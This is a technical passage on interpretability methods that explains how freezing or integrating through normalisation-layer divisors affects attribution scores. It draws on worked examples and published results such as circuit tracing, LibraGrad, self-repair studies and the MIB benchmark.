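ordinary: (1/‖x‖)(I − x̂x̂ᵀ)  frozen: (1/‖x‖)I

With the divisor held fixed, input times gradient returns the whole output instead of zero. In software, a researcher marks the divisor as a constant for differentiation, an operation usually called "stop-gradient" or "detach". The forward pass still produces the same numbers, and one backward pass gives every component's share of a logit.

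We can also hold the divisor fixed in the forward pass by storing it and reusing it after changing a component. This gives the frozen share a precise causal meaning, as the amount by which the output would fall if we removed the component and kept the old divisor. In the running example, removing the MLP vector with the divisor fixed would lower the output by (0.447, 0), leaving (0.447, 0.447). If the layer recomputes its divisor, the output is (0.707, 0.707) instead.

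### The rescaling that belongs to no component

Now suppose we want to explain the change from a baseline a to an endpoint b, where the components v₁, …, v_K make up the difference. For n(x), the change splits exactly as

n(b) − n(a) = Σ v_k/‖b‖ + (1/‖b‖ − 1/‖a‖)a.

The actual change is the sum of the frozen shares of the added components, plus a term for the rescaling of what was already in the stream. In the running example, the frozen shares sum to (0.447, 0.447) and the rescaling term is (−0.553, 0), so the actual change is (−0.106, 0.447).

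| Method | Attention's share | MLP's share | Total | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen denominator | (0, 0.447) | (0.447, 0) | (0.447, 0.447) | 120% |
| Endpoint derivative | (−0.179, 0.358) | (0.089, −0.179) | (−0.089, 0.179) | 59% |
| Straight path | (−0.160, 0.608) | (0.055, −0.160) | (−0.106, 0.447) | 0 |

With the divisor frozen, the total is correct in the second coordinate because the starting vector is zero there. But the frozen shares leave out the MLP's diluting effect on that coordinate. Integrating along the straight path includes this effect and attributes a reduction of 0.160 to the MLP.

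The rescaling term disappears when the stream has the same length at both ends of the path. With the contrasting prompt as the baseline, the stream moves from (2, −1) to (2, 1), and the divisor is √5 at both ends. Freezing the divisor then attributes (0, 0.894) to attention, the exact change in output, while the endpoint derivative has an error of 45 per cent. The accuracy of freezing the divisor therefore depends on the two lengths.

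### Direct logit attribution, relevance propagation and attribution graphs

The simplest use of a fixed divisor is in direct logit attribution, which becomes exact, apart from any bias, if we divide each component's score by the final layer's stored divisor. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* traces this method to work from 2020 and 2021. It identifies the main limitation as the omission of a component's effects through later layers, which makes the scores of early layers hard to interpret. The paper's own method includes these indirect effects by carrying the logit's direction backwards through the whole network, dividing by the stored divisor at each RMSNorm.

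Layer-wise relevance propagation also works backwards, redistributing an output score from layer to layer while aiming to keep the total the same. Ali and colleagues remedy relevance collapse with a rule of this kind that holds the divisor constant. They also treat the attention weights as constants. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) object in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* that this can discard crucial information about why a model attended to a particular token.

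In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) hold normalisation divisors fixed to draw "attribution graphs", which trace the steps behind a prediction. They replace a model's MLP blocks with a trained substitute made of features, internal units that are easier to interpret than neurons. They then run the original model on one prompt, store its attention patterns and divisors, and hold these constant. They also add correction terms for the substitute's errors. Each feature's input is then a linear function of the earlier features, the token embeddings and the corrections.

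The weight of an edge from a source feature to a target feature is the source's activation multiplied by the derivative of the target's input with respect to that activation. The backward pass that computes this derivative stops at MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalisation divisors. The weights of the edges entering a feature then add up exactly to its input before the activation function. This completeness of value comes from removing the nonlinear steps between features, so the edges cannot show how one feature affects another by changing a divisor.

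Holding attention patterns fixed in the same way was a serious limitation. When a model copied a name from earlier in the prompt, the graph could show where the name came from but not why the model attended to that position. In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues added a method that explains attention patterns through interactions between features.

### LibraGrad

Mehri and colleagues extend the argument for freezing to the other nonlinear parts of a transformer. They ask that the derivatives account for the output's full value:

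f(x) = J_x x + Σ J_b b,

where J_x is the Jacobian with respect to the input and J_b is the Jacobian with respect to a bias b. Any function that is affine near x meets this condition. So do sums and compositions of such functions, including image classifiers built from convolutions, ReLU and batch normalisation.

Multiplication and division both break the condition. If two factors each satisfy it, input times gradient counts their product twice, once through each factor. For example, the derivative of x² at x = 3 is 6, and multiplying by 3 gives 18, twice the function's value of 9. In a quotient of two such functions, the numerator adds the value once and the denominator subtracts it once, so the total is zero. This is why input times gradient sums to zero at a LayerNorm, apart from the small effect of ε.

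The remedy, LibraGrad, changes only the backward pass. It holds constant the divisor in LayerNorm, the attention weights, and the gate in smooth activation functions such as GELU. In attention, derivatives therefore pass only through the vectors being averaged. Where two branches multiply each other, LibraGrad halves the derivative of each. With these changes the whole transformer satisfies the condition without extra computation.

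They tested it on ViT-B, a medium-sized vision transformer, with 1,000 images from each of four datasets. The test hides parts of an image from highest to lowest attribution and measures how quickly the classifier's accuracy falls. Higher scores are better.

| Method | Ordinary derivatives | With LibraGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 26.9 | – |
| Integrated gradients | 36.6 | – |
| Input times gradient | 37.0 | 38.1 |
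| GenAtt | 53.4 | 55.2 |
| AttCAT | 49.4 | 61.8 |
| FullGrad+ | 48.1 | 62.8 |

GenAtt and AttCAT combine derivatives with attention weights, and FullGrad+ sums input times gradient over all layers and includes the biases. The corrections raise every average in the table, but not every individual result. On the medical X-ray dataset, LibraGrad lowered the score of input times gradient from 25.5 to 21.6.

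The scores are not enough to determine whether freezing is better than integrating through a normalisation layer. LibraGrad also changes attention and the activation functions, and the table does not report the effect of each change separately. In the most direct comparison, integrated gradients and corrected input times gradient differ by only 1.5 points. FullGrad+ scores much higher, but it also collects information from every layer. Integrated gradients also used a zero baseline, which is particularly poor for normalisation layers.

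### When freezing is more accurate than the ordinary derivative

Activation patching measures a component's effect by replacing its activation on a "clean" prompt with its activation from a second prompt. A large model can have billions of components, so testing them all takes too long. Attribution patching instead multiplies the difference between the two activations by the derivative at the clean run. This estimates the effect of every component with two forward passes and one backward pass.

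In 2022 Neel Nanda, who had proposed attribution patching, raised a concern about using it on the residual stream. A linear approximation of the normalisation layer could be poor if the patched vector is very different from the clean one but has a similar length. He suggested holding the divisor fixed in the backward pass. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) analysed this suggestion in *AtP* for a model consisting only of n(x) = x/‖x‖, the function from the running example.

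Let b be the clean vector and a the patched one. Write t = ‖a‖/‖b‖ for the ratio of their lengths and c for the cosine of the angle between them. The ordinary derivative at b has the squared error found earlier for single-point linearisation:

(1 − c)² + (1 − c²)(1 − t)².

With the divisor frozen, the estimate of the new output is a/‖b‖. This has the right direction but length t instead of 1, so its error is |t − 1|. Freezing is more accurate when

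(t − 1)² < (1 − c)² + (1 − c²)(t − 1)².

Moving the last term to the left leaves c²(t − 1)² < (1 − c)², and therefore

|t − 1| < (1 − c)/|c|.

If the vectors are at right angles, c is zero and freezing is always more accurate. Otherwise the condition sets a range for t:

| Angle between clean and patched vectors | Freezing is more accurate when t is between |
|---|---|
| 10° | 0.985 and 1.015 |
| 30° | 0.85 and 1.15 |
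| 45° | 0.59 and 1.41 |
| 60° | 0 and 2 |
| 75° | 0 and 3.9 |

In the running example, with the endpoint as the clean vector and the start as the patched one, the limit (1 − c)/c is 0.118. The difference in length, |t − 1| = 0.553, well exceeds this limit, which agrees with the errors of 120 and 59 per cent above.

Kramár and colleagues plotted the difference between the two errors, and the inequality reproduces the main features of their plot. Freezing is always better when the lengths are equal, since t − 1 is then zero. They also report that freezing is better at every angle above 60 degrees, unless the patched vector's component along the clean direction exceeds the clean vector's length. For angles between 60 and 90 degrees, the inequality reduces to t < 1/c, or tc < 1, which matches their condition because tc is that component divided by the clean vector's length.

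Beyond 90 degrees their rule needs another exception. The inequality becomes t < 2 + 1/|c|, so freezing the divisor can give a larger error than the ordinary derivative if the patched vector points away from the clean one and is more than three times as long. For a clean vector of (1, 0) and a patched vector of (−4, 0), the frozen estimate has an error of 3 and the ordinary derivative has an error of 2. Such a large reversal is probably rare in a real model.

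For small patches, the ordinary derivative is usually more accurate than freezing the divisor. The two estimates differ only in the part of the step that lies along the clean vector, which freezing keeps and the ordinary derivative removes. This part has almost no effect on the direction of the stream. If a patch lengthens the clean vector by 10 per cent without turning it, the output stays the same. The ordinary derivative predicts this exactly, while freezing predicts an output 10 per cent longer. If a step is at right angles to the clean vector, the two estimates are identical. Many steps in a high-dimensional stream could be nearly at right angles to it, so the choice would hardly matter for them.

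Kramár and colleagues therefore expect freezing to be unhelpful for almost all the components they studied, whose patches were small relative to the whole stream. They think it is likely to help when a researcher patches the whole residual stream. They did not test either prediction on a trained model. For a single normalisation layer, the test is unnecessary because the layer's actual output at the patched vector is easy to compute. The choice of whether to freeze matters when one backward pass goes through many layers.

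Freezing the divisor can also reduce computation. The connection from one component to another is then a product of weight matrices divided by a single number, so a researcher can multiply the matrices once and reuse the result for every token. For connections between individual MLP neurons, Kramár and colleagues calculate that this reduces the work for each pair of neurons at each token by a factor equal to the width of the stream. However, the combined matrices can take up many times more storage than the original weights.

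### Is the rescaling a side effect?

Supporters of freezing argue that the rescaling hides what a component contributes. Edin and colleagues describe normalisation as zero-sum, because the layer scales all components down when one grows and amplifies the rest when a researcher removes one. An ordinary derivative includes this compensation and so makes the component look less important than it is. On this view, the frozen share is the better measure because it measures the component's output before the layer adjusted everything else.

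The argument against holding the divisor fixed is that the network divides by a changing number, and later layers receive the result. Mohammadpour and Franke's small transformers, for example, depended on the final LayerNorm to represent how strong the evidence was.

Ameisen and colleagues, who rely on frozen denominators, found some support for this objection when they tested their own method. They made the same changes in the original model and in the linearised version behind the graphs, then compared the effects. One layer later, the two sets of effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised mean squared error of about 0.4. Over further layers, the direction of the effects became gradually less accurate, while their size could become badly wrong. They suspect that the missing denominators are responsible.

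This explanation is plausible because a real normalisation layer limits the effect of a large disturbance by dividing by a larger number, whereas a frozen one passes it on in full. But Ameisen and colleagues did not restore the denominators to check, and the linearised version differs from the model in other ways too. The graphs were still useful for comparing influences. When they removed one feature and measured the effect on another, the graph's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects.

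The frozen shares and the rescaling term add up to the same change, so both sides can accept the algebra, but they disagree about whether the rescaling should count towards a component's importance. Experiments can measure the rescaling and test whether leaving it out helps with a particular task.

### Self-repair through LayerNorm

When researchers remove part of a language model, the output often changes less than they expect because other parts compensate. This is called self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measured it for individual attention heads in several model families, using up to a million tokens of ordinary training text for each model.

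They define a head's direct effect as its share of the correct next token's logit, with the divisor held fixed. They then replace the head's output with its output on unrelated text and measure the change in the logit. Self-repair is the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. For example, if the direct effect falls from 0.5 to 0 but the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

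Normalisation alone can produce such a repair. Let S be the divisor before the replacement and S′ the divisor after it. If no later block responds, the change in the logit is

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE,

where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. If removing the head shortens the stream, S/S′ is greater than 1 and the layer amplifies everything that remains.

We can check this formula in the running example with a logit that adds the two output coordinates. Its value is 1.342, and attention's frozen share is 0.447. Removing the attention vector shortens the stream from 2.236 to 2, so S/S′ = 1.118. The formula gives 0.118 × 1.342 − 1.118 × 0.447 = −0.342, which matches the logit's actual fall from 1.342 to 1. The layer has repaired 0.106, or 24 per cent of the direct effect.

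A much smaller change in the divisor can matter when the logit is large. Suppose the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and the divisor falls by about 2 per cent, so that S/S′ = 1.02. Amplifying the existing logit adds 0.30 and removing the head subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21.

Rushing and Nanda measured the ratio for one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, on the 2 per cent of tokens where it had the largest direct effect. They tried three ways of removing its output:

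| Replacement for the head's output | Tokens on which the divisor fell |
|---|---|
| Output on unrelated text | 90.66% |
| The head's average output | 98.75% |
| Zero | 100% |

They suggest that the divisor falls because a head that strongly predicts the correct token tends to point in the same direction as other components, so removing it shortens the residual stream vector. Because Pythia's blocks run in parallel, no other block can respond to a head in the last layer, so all of its self-repair must come from the final LayerNorm. Replacing the output of another head in that layer with zero sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head's direct effect had been positive.

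To estimate the size of the effect across many heads, they subtracted the changes in the direct effects of all later heads and MLPs from the total self-repair and attributed the remainder to LayerNorm. On average, this remainder was around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect across many layers.

This figure is rough, and they present it as evidence that the effect exists, not as a precise measurement. They calculated it token by token and limited each value to between 0 and 100 per cent, which raises the average by turning negative values into zero and lowers it by reducing values above 100 to 100. Their summary also describes it as about 30 per cent of *self-repair*, which is a different quantity from 30 per cent of the direct effect. Other repair came from later blocks, including MLP neurons that normally cancel part of a head's output and stop doing so when the head is removed.

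Rushing and Nanda conclude that LayerNorm's repair looks like a side effect of how the removal changes the length of the stream. They recommend freezing LayerNorm during the experiment, or replacing the head's output with something other than zero. This makes sense for studying whether later blocks respond to the loss of a head. But their measurements also support the opposing view, that the experiment exposes an effect already present in the normal model. If setting a head's output to zero lowers the divisor, then the head was raising the divisor in the normal run, and so shrinking every other contribution.

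### LayerNorm freeze in circuit finding

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that is responsible for a particular behaviour. Edin and colleagues tested frozen denominators as one part of a method for finding circuits, called GIM. It makes three changes to the backward pass:

- It holds the normalisation divisor constant, which they call "LayerNorm freeze".
- It divides the derivative by two wherever two quantities that depend on the same input multiply each other.
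- It flattens the attention weights when computing their derivatives, because attention also compensates when a researcher changes only one score.

On a public benchmark of circuit-finding methods, GIM averaged 2.13, compared with 0.93 for the same approach with ordinary derivatives and 1.56 for the best version that used integrated gradients. The score reflects how well the selected circuits preserve the model's performance, and random selection gets 0.27. On a second measure, which ignores the sign of the attributions, GIM and the integrated version did about equally well.

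These comparisons combine all three changes. To isolate the freeze, Edin and colleagues removed it from GIM and left the other two in place. They ran this test on a related task, attributing a model's answer to the words of its prompt, because it takes less computation. They scored the results in two ways. Comprehensiveness is high if removing the highest-ranked words has a large effect on the output, and sufficiency is low if keeping only those words preserves it. The table averages their results over six datasets:

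| Model | Comprehensiveness with freeze → without | Sufficiency with freeze → without |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.56 → 0.44 | 0.13 → 0.45 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.68 → 0.46 | 0.26 → 0.51 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.73 → 0.55 | 0.36 → 0.65 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 0.70 → 0.55 | 0.29 → 0.73 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 0.69 → 0.77 | 0.40 → 0.47 |

Removing the freeze worsened sufficiency in 29 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset, and comprehensiveness in 22. For the largest Qwen model, however, it improved comprehensiveness on five datasets and left it unchanged on the sixth.

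This is the clearest evidence that freezing helps in practice, though only in combination with the other corrections. Edin and colleagues report that the freeze and the division by two work considerably better together than alone, so adding the freeze to plain derivatives might help less. Both scores also depend on removing many words at once, and a derivative that subtracts each word's compensation separately is poorly suited to predicting that joint effect. Edin and colleagues similarly note that, for attention, whether to estimate a separate or a joint effect depends on the causal question.

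### A control for backup heads

Gong, Lu and colleagues' *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) froze the divisor in the forward pass to check whether rescaling could explain an apparent case of self-repair. They studied GPT-2 small on prompts such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where the correct continuation is "Mary". Three attention heads normally copy the name to the output. Removing all three reduces the logit difference between the correct and wrong names only from 2.57 to 2.29, because other heads take over.

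Earlier research had identified eight of these backup heads. To find them automatically, Gong and colleagues measured the effect of removing each remaining head twice, once with the three main heads present and once without them. They ranked the heads by how much the effect grew. The ranking had an AUC of 0.941, meaning a randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time.

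Rescaling could have produced some of this growth. Removing the main heads changes the divisors of later LayerNorms, which changes the effect of every head downstream, whether or not it is a backup. When the removals were repeated with every divisor held at its value from the intact model, the AUC rose to 0.983. The backup heads kept about 80 per cent of their growth, while the average growth of the other heads fell below zero.

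In this circuit, rescaling accounted for a minority of the growth in the backup heads. Its main effect was to make unrelated heads look more like backups, so freezing the divisors was the right choice for separating the two groups. The test covers one well-studied behaviour in a small model, with only eight heads to find. It also evaluates only a ranking, not whether frozen shares give the right size for a change in the logit. The 20 per cent of growth that disappeared under freezing is part of that change, because the unmodified model recomputes its divisors.

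## What experiments show about the benefit of integrating

Freezing the divisor, differentiating once at the endpoint and averaging along a path can each give a component a different share. The path average is more accurate, but only experiments can show whether it also gives better explanations. The most direct test comes from Trędowicz and colleagues, who compared close counterparts of all three at the same normalisation layer when they published READ, a method for video classifiers, in October 2026. The path average did best overall, but by a small margin.

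### Three ways through the final normalisation layer

READ works on VideoMamba, a family of classifiers built on a selective state-space model. Such a model reads a sequence one token at a time and keeps a running state of fixed size, which it updates at every step. Most tokens are small patches of a video frame. In the scan that READ analyses, a special class token comes last, and the classifier normalises its final vector and multiplies it by one row of weights per class. READ then scores each patch for a given class:

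1. In each block, write the state at the class token as a sum with one term per patch. For a fixed clip this sum is exact. Each term is what the patch put into the state, reduced by the decay at every later step.
2. Convert each term into the vector that it adds to the class token's residual stream.
3. Take the inner product of that vector with a direction that stands for the class.
4. Add up the patch's scores over all blocks.

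The normalisation layer matters in step 3, where Trędowicz and colleagues compared three directions. One is the classifier's own row of weights. If the row includes the layer's learned gain, its scores differ from frozen-denominator shares only by a common factor, which has no effect on the ranking. Another is the gradient of the normalised logit at the final state, the same for every block. READ itself uses a path average. If r is the stream before a block, m the block's update and g the logit after normalisation, the block's direction is

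∫₀¹ ∇g(r + s·m) ds.

The gradient at the endpoint approximates the path-averaged gradient least well in the early blocks, because the first block changes the residual stream by almost the stream's whole length. The angle between the two gradients was 20 degrees at the first block and 1.4 degrees at the last.

Trędowicz and colleagues compute the integral with 16 Gauss–Legendre nodes, and the result agrees with the 64-node result to 2 × 10⁻⁷. The integral adds almost nothing to the running time. The block totals add up to the change in the normalised logit, whereas with the endpoint gradient the total came to only 24 to 35 per cent of the "plain sum", which is apparently the total that the classifier row gives.

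The projection in the Jacobian causes this kind of shortfall. It makes the endpoint gradient perpendicular to the final stream, so only the starting vector contributes to the total computed from that gradient.

To test the maps, Trędowicz and colleagues restored the parts of a masked clip in order, from highest-ranked to lowest, and recorded how quickly the class probability rose. They also removed parts from the full clip in the same order and recorded how quickly it fell. The faithfulness score is the area under the first curve minus the area under the second, so higher is better. They scored rankings of whole frames (temporal), patches within each frame (spatial) and all patches across all frames (joint). The table gives averages over 2,000 clips each from Something-Something v2, whose classes describe how people handle objects, and Kinetics-400, which has 400 action classes.

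| Dataset and level | Classifier row | Endpoint gradient | Path average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something-Something, temporal | 0.156 | 0.151 | 0.154 |
| Something-Something, spatial | 0.348 | 0.360 | 0.364 |
| Something-Something, joint | 0.373 | 0.384 | 0.390 |
| Kinetics-400, temporal | 0.130 | 0.144 | 0.144 |
| Kinetics-400, spatial | 0.396 | 0.420 | 0.433 |
| Kinetics-400, joint | 0.414 | 0.439 | 0.452 |

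On the joint measure, about two-thirds of the total improvement on each dataset came from moving from the classifier row to the endpoint gradient, and the rest came from averaging. The gain from averaging is small but unlikely to be chance, since all methods ran on the same clips and the standardised paired differences were 4.5 and 10.6. Temporal faithfulness on Kinetics-400 was a tie.

Averaging made a clearer difference on clips of pure noise, where no frame deserves more credit than another. Across 40 such clips, the correlation between a frame's score and its position with averaging was 0.07 for the Something-Something model and −0.29 for the Kinetics model. With the endpoint gradient instead, the correlations were −0.30 and −0.40, so early frames received more undeserved credit.

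### Correct totals and unchanged rankings

The endpoint gradient missed most of the total and still scored nearly as well as the path average. The running example shows how this can happen. Let the logit be the second output coordinate, which rises by 0.447, and follow the network's own order, with attention before the MLP:

| Direction | Attention's share | MLP's share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
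| Classifier row, divisor frozen | 0.447 | 0 | 0.447 |
| Endpoint gradient | 0.358 | −0.179 | 0.179 |
| Path average, block by block | 0.707 | −0.260 | 0.447 |

The endpoint gradient recovers 40 per cent of the change, but all three methods rank attention above the MLP. A test that restores or removes components in order of rank would therefore give the three methods the same score.

Within a single block the effect is stronger, because READ uses the same direction for every patch. For the attention block in the running example, the path average is (−0.293, 0.707) and the endpoint gradient is (−0.179, 0.358). The path average is 1.9 times as long, but their directions differ by only four degrees. Changing the length multiplies every patch's score in that block by the same factor, which corrects the block's total without reordering its patches. The change in length can still alter the final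 ranking by giving some blocks more weight than others.

READ also processes the scores afterwards. It keeps only the 96 most heavily weighted channels in each block and reduces the score of any patch on which blocks or channels disagree. Averaging improved the joint score by 0.010 on Something-Something and 0.024 on Kinetics without these and the other corrections, but by only 0.006 and 0.013 with them, so the processing seems to remove some of the same errors as averaging.

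READ's integral is exact for the final normalisation layer, but the method treats later blocks as if they passed a block's output on unchanged, which is perhaps its most important limit. MambaLRP, an earlier method that carries relevance backwards through all the blocks, had higher joint scores in the main comparison, with 0.474 against READ's 0.390 on Something-Something and 0.547 against 0.452 on Kinetics. These gaps are many times larger than the gain from averaging. READ did better on temporal faithfulness for Kinetics (0.144 against 0.139) and for a third dataset of instructional videos (0.298 against 0.253).

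Integrating through the entire network did not easily solve the problem either, as ordinary integrated gradients with 16 steps had joint scores of only 0.217 and 0.245 on the same two datasets. The experiments cover only VideoMamba classifiers that predict from a class token, so the small benefit of averaging might not carry over to language models.

### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

Another way to measure how much error normalisation causes is to remove it. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues did this for all four sizes of GPT-2 in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025). They replaced each LayerNorm's divisor with a constant, its average over a batch of text, which makes the layer affine, as batch normalisation is after training. Replacing every divisor at once ruined the model, so they replaced them one at a time and trained the model briefly after each replacement, for 300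 to 800 steps in total.

The models without LayerNorm predicted text almost as well as the best version that still had it. Their cross-entropy loss, a measure of prediction error, was 0.03 to 0.10 higher on text filtered to resemble the training data. As a control, Baroni and colleagues gave other copies of GPT-2 the same amount of extra training but kept LayerNorm.

They then tested direct logit attribution on every attention head of GPT-2 Small, using 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. For each head, they calculated its contribution to the correct token's logit with the LayerNorm divisor frozen. They compared this with the actual change in the logit when they subtracted the head's output from the final residual stream and recomputed the LayerNorm. No blocks run after the subtraction, so any difference between the two values comes entirely from the final LayerNorm.

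In the original model, the average discrepancy was 49 per cent of the average effect, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 30 to 66. In the control it was 58 per cent. Without LayerNorm it was zero, because the two calculations are then the same.

The error is 49 per cent, even though a typical head is small compared with the whole stream, because removing the head also rescales the rest of the logit. A change of 2 per cent in the divisor can outweigh much of a small head's own contribution, as in the earlier example of self-repair. The result shows that frozen shares are often a poor estimate of the effect of removing one head. It does not show that a path integral is necessary, since recomputing the layer once gives the exact answer.

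Removing LayerNorm also disabled some of the model's computation. GPT-2 Medium has "confidence neurons" in its last MLP block, which have large output weights but affect all logits about equally. Baroni and colleagues held each of three such neurons at its average activation. This worsened the original model's predictions but had no effect on the version without LayerNorm. These neurons apparently work by changing the divisor in the final LayerNorm. A frozen-denominator attribution would therefore miss most of their effect, but an attribution that differentiates through the divisor can include it.

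Removing LayerNorm did not make attribution patching more accurate. Baroni and colleagues patched the residual stream before each block of GPT-2 Small on 480 name-completion prompts, a location where earlier researchers had expected LayerNorm to cause particular trouble. For each layer, Baroni and colleagues summed the absolute errors of attribution patching over token positions and subtracted the total for the model without LayerNorm from the total for the control, so a positive difference would mean that removal helped. The difference averaged −0.026 across layers, with a standard deviation of 0.082.

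They conclude that other nonlinearities probably limit attribution patching. After a patch in the residual stream, every later block recomputes its attention weights, which depend on exponentials of inner products, and passes the result through the nonlinear activation functions of its MLP. A single gradient treats these steps as linear, and integrating exactly through each normalisation layer would not remove the resulting errors.

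However, without normalisation, the retrained model's blocks receive inputs of more varied sizes. This could increase the error from the other nonlinearities and hide any improvement from removing LayerNorm. The experiment is therefore good evidence that LayerNorm is not the only major source of error in GPT-2 Small, but weaker evidence that LayerNorm contributes little error in the original model.

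### Averaging gradients through the whole network

Most experiments on language models average the gradient of the entire network, so they measure the benefit of integrating through attention, activation functions and normalisation together, rather than through normalisation alone.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores the connections between components. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) gives the score for the edge from component u to component v as

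(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥL,

where zᵤ and z′ᵤ are the outputs of u on a clean and a corrupted prompt, and ∇ᵥL is the gradient of the chosen metric L with respect to the input of v. One backward pass supplies the gradients for every edge.

These scores can be far from the effects of actually patching each edge. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that the scores accounted for only 27 per cent of the variance in the true effects and were typically about twice as large as those effects. For the outlying edges, the metric followed a curve that flattened between the clean and corrupted activations, so its initial slope overstated the final change. The derivative at the start of the running example overstates the change for the same reason.

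A single gradient can also be too small. *Beyond Patching* (2026), which presents a newer method for finding circuits by analysing the spectrum of gradients, describes the usual case, in which the metric is nearly flat at the clean input and the gradient there is close to zero even for an edge that matters.

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* addressed this problem with EAP-IG, which replaces the single gradient with the average gradient at m points on a straight line between the two prompts' embeddings. In theory this takes m times as long. At the level of components, EAP-IG lacks the completeness of ordinary integrated gradients because it multiplies the average gradient by the whole difference in u's output. This product would be exact if u's output moved along a straight line at a constant rate, but the layers between the embeddings and u generally bend its path.

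### Scores on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compared these methods on a common set of models and tasks. This is the benchmark on which Edin and colleagues tested their method GIM, which freezes the divisor. To evaluate a circuit C, they replace every activation outside it with its value on a contrasting prompt and compute

faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)],

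where m is the difference between the logits of two answers, N is the full model and ∅ is the model with every component replaced. A value of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the full model's preference between the answers. They repeat this for ten circuit sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the edges to all of them, and derive two scores:

- **CPR** is the area under the faithfulness curve. Higher values mean that the method finds components which help the model perform the task.
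- **CMD** is the area between the curve and 1. Lower values mean that the circuits behave more like the full model.

The table gives CMD for a single gradient and for two methods that average over five steps. One of these methods interpolates the inputs, as described above. The other interpolates internal activations, which multiplies the number of passes by the number of layers.

| Task and model | One gradient | Five steps, inputs | Five steps, activations |
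|---|---|---|---|
| Name completion, GPT-2 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Name completion, Qwen-2.5 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Name completion, Gemma-2 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Name completion, Llama-3.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Multiple choice, Gemma-2 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
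| Easy science questions, Gemma-2 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Easy science questions, Llama-3.1 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Average | 0.075 | 0.068 | 0.095 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that averaging over the inputs is the best method overall on both scores. For CMD, its advantage over one gradient depends on a single row, name completion in Qwen-2.5. Without that row, the averages would be 0.068 for one gradient and 0.073 for five steps.

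The benefit is clearer for CPR. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, ran both methods on six combinations of model and task from the benchmark. Averaging raised CPR in all six, from 1.28 to 3.29 for name completion in Gemma-2 but only from 1.43 to 1.60 for the easy science questions. It improved CMD in three and worsened it in the other three. For name completion in Qwen-2.5, they measured a CMD of only 0.041 with one gradient, compared with 0.15 in the table above, so the large advantage in the table may depend on experimental details.

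A better estimate of each edge's effect does not guarantee a better circuit. When Mueller and colleagues patched every edge exactly, the CMD for name completion in Qwen-2.5 was 0.49, much worse than with either approximation. Exact patching is so slow that they had to use fewer examples. It also measures the effect of each edge alone, whereas the benchmark replaces many edges at once.

Later entrants improved their results in other ways. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well in a competition on the benchmark.

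### One component at a time

Zhang and Wang's main experiments measure the approximation error more directly. For each attention head, they moved only that head's output from its clean value to its corrupted value and averaged the gradient over ten points. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the exact integral equals the effect of patching that head alone. Their error measure is the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. These are the results for name completion:

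| Model | One gradient | Ten-step average | Second-order, one step | Second-order, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 18.1% | 3.3% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8% | 3.2% | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16.5% | 6.6% | 9.1% | 6.6% |
| Pythia-410M | 22.3% | 17.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8% | – | 8.4% | 3.5% |

Averaging reduced the error in every model tested. It also helped on two other tasks, but by less. For factual recall in Pythia-410M, the error fell only from 69 to 64 per cent. More steps should bring the error to zero, but for name completion in the same model it was still 18.5 per cent with 35 steps. Either the metric changes very abruptly along the path, or the integral and the reference measurement differ in some way that the paper does not identify.

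The second-order columns are Zhang and Wang's alternative. It adds a correction for curvature to the ordinary estimate:

∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ,

where M is the metric, δ is the change in the activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives. Two backward passes are enough, because the method needs only the product of H with δ. The five-step version divides δ into five parts and applies the correction to each, which makes it another numerical rule for the same integral.

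The running example shows why adding a second-order term can increase the error. At the endpoint (2, 1), the term reduces the relative error from 59 to 33 per cent, but at the start (1, 0) it raises the error from 122 to 130 per cent. The singularities of the normalisation layer lie at α = −0.5 ± 0.5i, a distance of 0.71 from the start, so a series expansion around the start does not converge at the end of the path, where α = 1. Something similar may have happened in Pythia-410M, where it was reported that the changes were too large for a single expansion.

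Integrating separately for each head takes a lot of computation. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so ten steps require 10,240 backward passes per prompt. This takes about 25 days per task on one GPU, so Zhang and Wang left that result out. EAP-IG moves all components together and needs only a few passes in total, but it measures a different quantity, because each score then includes part of the joint effects.

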